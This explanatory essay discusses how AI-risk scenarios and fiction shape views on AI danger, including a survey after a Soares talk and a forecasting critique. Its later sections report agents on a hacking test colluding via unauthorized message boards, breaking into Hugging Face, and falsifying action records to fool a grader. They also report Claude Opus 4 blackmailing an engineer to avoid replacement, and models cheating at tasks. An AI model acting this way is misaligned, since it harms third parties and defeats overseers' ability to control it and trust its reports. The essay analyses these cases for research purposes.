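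The book's online appendix lists real cases, such as models that cheated at programming tasks or, in a constructed test, chose to let a person die to avoid being shut down. Barnett and colleagues reply that cheating and self-preservation are very human, so these cases don't support the claim that AI will have alien preferences. A commenter on the essay answered that this hardly matters, because a superintelligent human with selfish goals would be dangerous too.

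Barnett and colleagues' most serious charge is that no observation could count against Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. If an AI behaves badly, they take it as support, but if it behaves well, they say it was trained to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office plans to poison everyone.

The charge is partly right. If an AI would act friendly whether or not it was safe, its friendliness is weak evidence of safety and no evidence of danger, so Yudkowsky and Soares need other evidence. Experiments on existing models could supply some, but nobody can safely test what happens once an AI is strong enough to defeat humanity. The last step of their argument is therefore hard to check, even if it is true.

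Barnett and colleagues show in their own essay that the argument can be separated from the stories, since they answer it without discussing Sable's actions. They say training should shape an AI's goals more precisely than evolution shapes a brain's, because training adjusts every connection directly, while evolution can influence a brain only through a small number of genes. They also expect AI to pass through many stages between harmless and unstoppable, which would give people time to find and fix mistakes.

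The critics also use invented examples in their arguments, including the cookies and a population of genetically enhanced humans. Like Yudkowsky and Soares's Mink and Sable, these examples help explain the argument but add no evidence for it.

### A survey before and after a talk

Soares spoke about the book at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. He and Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who led the discussion, report the audience's views before and after the event in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

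Attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, if companies developed it largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match the answers of 89 who completed both questionnaires. The average estimate in this group rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, with 29 raising their estimate, 6 lowering it and 54 keeping it the same.

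The median rose much more, from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could only move from the middle of one range to the middle of the next.

People who knew less about the subject changed their minds more often. (The table leaves out one person who had never heard of it.)

| How much they had heard about the risk | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
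|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Only two of the self-described experts changed their answer, which is too few to show that experts became less worried. Newcomers may have changed their minds more because the arguments were new to them. They may also have been less able to spot weaknesses because they knew less about the subject. Attendees rated their familiarity only after the event, so the talk could have affected those ratings.

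The survey had no control group, such as people randomly invited to a talk by a critic instead. Although it was anonymous, some people may have given a higher figure because they had just heard a persuasive speaker and knew what he hoped they would say. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their median before it began was already ten times the 5% AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023.

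Kestin and Soares also report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the rise in estimates, comparing the observed split of 29 increases to 6 decreases with an even split. This is strong evidence that chance alone does not explain why more people in the room raised their estimates than lowered them, but it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

The survey can't show what the Sable story contributes either, because the audience heard a talk and a discussion, and Kestin and Soares did not ask about the story. Researchers could test this by giving some readers the whole book and others a copy without the Sable chapters. If readers of the whole book became more worried than the others, the difference would come from chapters meant as an illustration.

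### The memo from 2028 and the stock market

In February 2026 Citrini Research, an investment research firm, published a fictional memo that looks back from 2028 on an economic crisis caused by AI. Share prices fell soon afterwards, and some people blamed the memo. If they were right, the story had a measurable financial effect within days.

The timing fits, but many things affect share prices. Comparing the companies named in a story with similar companies it doesn't mention can help identify the cause. If a named company fell by 6% and its unnamed competitors fell by 4%, most of the fall probably came from something that affected the whole industry. The remaining two percentage points could be due to the story or to other news about that company. It would help to know what time the price started to fall and whether a competitor had announced a new product that morning.

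Even if the memo did cause share prices to fall, investors might have sold because they believed the forecast, because they noticed a weakness in a company that they could have found in its accounts, or because they expected other readers to panic. None of these reasons would show that the crisis was likely.

### Tests a reader can apply

A useful scenario contains claims that could be proved wrong by a certain date. *AI 2027* has many, while Sable's story doesn't commit its authors to any. Vague wording can weaken even a dated claim. One reader of the February grading complained that *AI 2027* has companies updating their models "frequently" without defining the word, which makes the prediction hard to mark wrong. The AI Futures Project created a larger problem in August 2026 by announcing that its forecasts now assume AI develops as fast as technically possible. If governments slow AI down,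 a missed date will no longer be clear evidence against the forecast.

Readers should also look for a stated probability and consider what the outcome could show about it. Suppose one person gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and another gives it 1%. If it arrives, the evidence favours the first forecast by a factor of 20. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the second by a factor of only about 1.2 (0.99 divided by 0.80), which is rather weak support for the sceptic's view.

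Alternative branches help only if they differ on the points people dispute. The two endings of *AI 2027* share a history until late 2027, and both include superintelligence, so neither represents a future in which AI progress stalls. By contrast, the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* includes a scenario in which businesses adopt AI slowly and investors stop paying for huge new data centres. Readers of several scenarios should still check that their own probabilities for rival futures don't add up to more than 100%, the mistake Tetlock's experts made.

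The argument should also hold without the characters, as Turing's does without *Erewhon*. One premise of *AI 2027* would be that AI can speed up AI research faster than new improvements become harder to find. A reader can look for evidence for or against that without deciding whether OpenBrain's employees behave believably.

Finally, somebody should grade the scenario later, preferably someone other than its authors, using measures chosen in advance and counting the failed predictions. Readers should be equally careful with a forecaster's earlier record. The *AI 2027* website lists four successes from a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, including limits on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million, but says only that he also "got many things wrong".

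A forecast's grade is also hard to interpret without a rival forecast to compare it with. *AI 2027* offered prizes for alternative scenarios, but Lifland was disappointed by the entries. If a sceptic had published an equally detailed forecast in April 2025, readers could now compare the two on the same measures. They would learn most from predictions about how AI systems behave when their instructions conflict with their training, because a safe future and a catastrophic one should first differ there.

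## The first AI incidents and the stories used to explain them

By the summer of 2026, people discussing what AI systems do when a rule gets in the way of a task had more than scenarios to draw on. Over several days in July, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps, without a person approving each one.) Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before anyone had publicly identified the model behind it. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) appeared about a week later. The break-in left detailed records of AI systems cooperating in something their instructions prohibited, though it was nothing like a takeover.

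### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which each agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden code as proof. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way, which was not intended. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. Some agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, noticed traces of other agents on a shared system, and began leaving messages there.

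Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents were mainly concerned with how OpenAI would score their work. Within hours they had found a way to calculate the hidden codes, but they believed an automated grader would read the record of their actions and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified weakness. They spent days looking for ways to fool this grader, and attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how the grader worked. OpenAI had not set up such a grader, so the agents could have passed by handing in the codes they already had.

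METR looked at the reasoning that 100 agents wrote around the time they joined the attack. It found that 97 were interested in information about the scoring, which was the main motive for about 60. Many also hoped to find solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. These counts are rough because AI assistants did the sorting, METR had no time to check it in detail, and the assistants ran on one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Written reasoning may also leave out some of what drives an agent's behaviour.

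### How far the incident resembled a film

Some of the OpenAI agents in METR's findings ran experiments that were likely to end their own work, because the results might help other agents. HAL does almost the opposite in *2001*, killing to save itself, and the findings don't describe hatred of people or a revolt either. One agent reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Many of these agents thought they had already lost their chance of passing, so they were giving up less than the word "sacrifice" suggests.

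Early reports made the agents sound more innocent than they were. Fortune (2026) suggested in late July that the models might not have considered their work cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR later found that agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task, and that ethical doubts rarely stopped them. One concluded, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part. None warned a person, and METR's search found at most six that had considered reporting what they saw.

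The agents also learned to falsify parts of the records of their actions to fool the grader. METR found only rare and weak signs that they intended to deceive people, but warned that its search could have missed stronger ones.

The incident involved ordinary human error of a kind that AI films tend to leave out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. On 4 July, for example, the agents' activity caused an outage in the shared system. OpenAI investigated, paused some tests and cleared out the messages, then started new tests on 7 July. By the next day the new agents were leaving messages for one another.

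The July intrusion was one of several incidents. OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorized message boards since at least May, and other companies' agents have done so too. OpenAI has said that its agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after Hugging Face shut them out. Anthropic has published a report on unintended actions by its Claude models during tests and internal use.

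### Why broadcasters still reached for *The Terminator*

NPR's *The AI apocalypse feels closer than ever... Hollywood saw it coming* used clips from *The Terminator*, *The Matrix*, *2001* and *Ex Machina* to discuss recent news about AI. The presenter Scott Detrow said the *Terminator* films had clearly warned that AI would seize power and kill people if they gave it too much control. Geoff Brumfiel, a science correspondent, described the Hugging Face agents and called their unpredictability "sci-fi coming to life".

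Some of these comparisons fit better than others. Brumfiel picked HAL and Ava, the robot in *Ex Machina*, because they do things their makers never intended, as OpenAI's agents did. He added that viewers of *Ex Machina* realize at the end that they never knew what Ava was thinking. This comparison is weaker, because METR had about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. *The Terminator* fits worst, because its machines have a motive that METR did not find in the agents.

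Brumfiel doubted that a *Terminator* scenario was close, and Detrow didn't think AI was anywhere near seizing nuclear weapons. But the programme opened with a clip about machines deciding to exterminate humanity and covered the hack only later, and nobody has measured what listeners concluded from the programme.

People can be very worried about the incident for reasons that don't come from the films. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had read the agents' messages. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, she gave her personal opinion that the incident was "a major warning shot" and might be the last one people get.

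### Models that have read the stories

Unlike films about asteroids, stories about AI may well influence how their subject behaves, because developers train language models on them. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next words in an enormous collection of text that includes novels, film plots and researchers' warnings. In post-training, developers use examples and feedback to turn it into a helpful assistant. If someone then puts the model in a situation from a film, it may continue the plot because such texts usually continue that way.

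Critics raise this possibility about the blackmail tests that Anthropic ran in 2025. In a fictional scenario, the company's model Claude Opus 4 learned that another AI system would replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Fortune (2025) explained that the model's only real options were to accept its replacement or attempt blackmail. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96% of runs.

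The Next Web (2026) sets out the objection that the test resembled the usual premise of stories about cornered AIs, and "Claude did what the stories said it would do." On this view, the result doesn't show that the model has goals of its own. The test's design gives the objection some support, because it combined a threatened machine, a guilty secret and a single way out, as a thriller might.

The reply is that harmful conduct matters whatever its source. An actor who plays a blackmailer doesn't threaten anyone, but a model with access to email could continue a blackmail plot by sending a threat to a real person.

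Why Claude used blackmail matters for predicting when a model will misbehave. If it was imitating stories, the danger should be greatest in situations that resemble them, and different training text might remove it. If it used blackmail because that was an effective way to keep pursuing its goal, similar trouble could arise wherever something obstructs a task, including in routine office work unlike anything in fiction.

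### Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think Anthropic's post-training more likely merely failed to prevent blackmail than accidentally encouraged it. Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, whereas the blackmail test let the model use tools and act on its own. In their view, the model fell back on its pretraining and treated the test as the start of a dramatic story. It had most likely learned from science fiction how AIs behave in such stories.

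The evidence for the role of stories comes mainly from two experiments. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, although it still misbehaved fairly often under its own name. In the other experiment, a model was trained on generated stories about AIs that behave well, together with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. This reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not designed to target blackmail.

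The second result shows that good stories can improve a model's behaviour, but it doesn't show that bad stories caused the blackmail. Driving lessons make people safer drivers whether or not they picked up bad habits from car chases in films. To test the cause directly, Anthropic would have to train a model without the science fiction and see whether it still blackmailed people.

Some headlines were more definite than the researchers, such as Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). Anthropic blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" in a post quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Such text includes essays by people who fear AI, as well as fiction. Jenny Kitzinger's complaint that scientists use science fiction as an "alibi" could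 apply to Anthropic, which blamed the internet for its product's behaviour, but the company also admitted that its own safety training had gaps.

Anthropic says that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. This is limited reassurance, because the company trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on similar scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations unlike its training. Kutasov and colleagues say their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in other situations.

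### Experiments that changed what models read

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues came closer to testing the cause. They trained four versions of a fairly small language model, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained the first on ordinary internet text. For the second, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with passages about hostile machines such as HAL. For the other two, they used the ordinary text plus about 1% machine-written documents, in which AIs behaved badly for one version and well for the other.

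Tice and colleagues then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of situations with two possible actions. The harmful action, such as avoiding shutdown, was one that would help with many goals. One of the situations came from *AI 2027*. The extra documents covered situations like some of these, and the researchers left the others out of the documents to test whether any effect would carry over to them. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action before post-training.

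| What the model read | Questions the extra documents covered | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The filtered model did better than the ordinary one on both sets of questions, which suggests that existing text about AI makes models' choices somewhat worse. Adding stories and articles about badly behaved AIs had a small effect on the questions they covered and none on the others. Adding ones about well-behaved AIs had a large effect on both sets. The change from 45% to 51% doesn't show that the model came to prefer harmful actions, because a model answering at random would choose them half the time.

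All four models then went through the same post-training, which removed the apparent damage from the hostile documents. Afterwards, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs chose the harmful action less often than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. The benefit of the good examples lasted through post-training. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

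These experiments don't isolate the effect of fiction. The extra documents included research papers, news reports and lectures as well as science fiction, and the filter removed factual discussion of AI along with the stories. The models were also much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and choosing between two written options is much easier than carrying out a plan. The researchers trained only one model of each main kind, so they couldn't measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

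Stories may influence a model even if they have nothing to do with AI. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained models on 6,000 stories about human characters. The assistant took on some of the characters' traits, and it was more likely to copy characters who resembled it, for example by being helpful. If machine characters have the same effect, HAL, a polite assistant with a calm voice, might influence a chatbot more than the Terminator does, but the experiments with human characters don't establish that.

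### How to tell a danger from an imitation

A test result that resembles a film could be evidence of danger, imitation of fiction, or both. For example, a model could get the idea of blackmail from a novel and use it because it works. A dramatic test is poor at distinguishing these possibilities because they would all produce much the same result.

Suppose a model that pursues its own survival would blackmail the engineer in 60% of dramatic tests, and one that only imitates stories would do so in 50%. A single case of blackmail then has a likelihood ratio of 1.2 in favour of the survival explanation, which is very weak evidence. Now suppose the testers bury the same threat and secret in routine paperwork, and the rates are 60% and 5%, which gives a ratio of 12. About 14 independent cases of blackmail in the dramatic test would provide as much evidence as one in the routine version.

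Testers could also keep the drama but make blackmail useless, for instance by completing the replacement before the model learns of it. A model that blackmails the engineer anyway is probably following a plot. If it blackmails only when the threat could work, and finds other methods when blackmail is blocked, it is more likely to be pursuing a goal. Changing the AI's name, as Anthropic did, is also useful, but it doesn't remove the drama.

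Training records could provide more direct evidence of whether stories caused a behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. If an agent began cheating only after being rewarded for it in training, stories would be a less likely cause. If a model cheated just as often after its developers had removed stories about AI from its training text, those stories could hardly be the main cause.

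The Hugging Face attack looks less like imitation than the blackmail tests do. Nobody had put the agents in a dramatic scene, and few films are about machines concerned with their test results. The agents also kept adapting to obstacles for days. But they wrote about the "collective" and "permadeath", a video-game term for a character's permanent death, so they may have borrowed some language from fiction. Their training text probably also included research on AI systems that cheat in tests. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to cooperate in certain situations, which might explain why they helped one another. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

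### Why the incidents do not give a frequency

Researchers can study these incidents even though no AI takeover has happened, but they can't use them to calculate a yearly chance of catastrophe. It isn't even clear how to count them. The July attack could count as one incident or as 700, one for each agent that broke the rules. The agents were reading one another's messages, so treating them as independent cases would exaggerate the number of incidents.

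The number of known AI incidents depends on how carefully people look for them, as did the number of suspected German spies in Edwardian Britain. It also depends on how much companies publish. A rise from two reports to ten could mean that AI has become less safe, that more people are using agents, or that companies have become more open. Test conditions can affect the number too. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the hacking test, and METR thinks they would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

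A catastrophe would also require several things that did not happen in July. Suppose someone used to think there was a 20% chance that agents would ever cooperate in a serious violation of their instructions, and now thinks there is a 90% chance that future agents will. If such a violation has a 1% chance of leading to a catastrophe, the estimated risk of catastrophe rises from 0.2% to 0.9%. If the chance is 10%, it rises from 2% to 9%. The estimate becomes 4.5 times as high in both cases, but the incident provides little evidence about whether 1% or 10% is right.

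The incident provides some evidence about the later steps. A company might hope that its AI agents would report one another for breaking the rules, but METR found no agent in its records that did so. On the other hand, Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents, though most of the others had already stopped running for reasons METR could not determine. Neither fact shows how people would cope with much more capable agents.

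Small asteroid impacts help astronomers estimate how often large ones happen because the same physical process causes both, and asteroid sizes follow a fairly regular pattern. Researchers know of no such pattern linking small AI incidents to large ones. Companies may fix a fault after each incident, which would make the next one less likely, or they may release more capable agents that can do more damage. Companies could at least publish how many test runs they carry out and how many involve serious violations, using the same definition each time. Those figures would show how often small incidents happen with a particular model under particular conditions.
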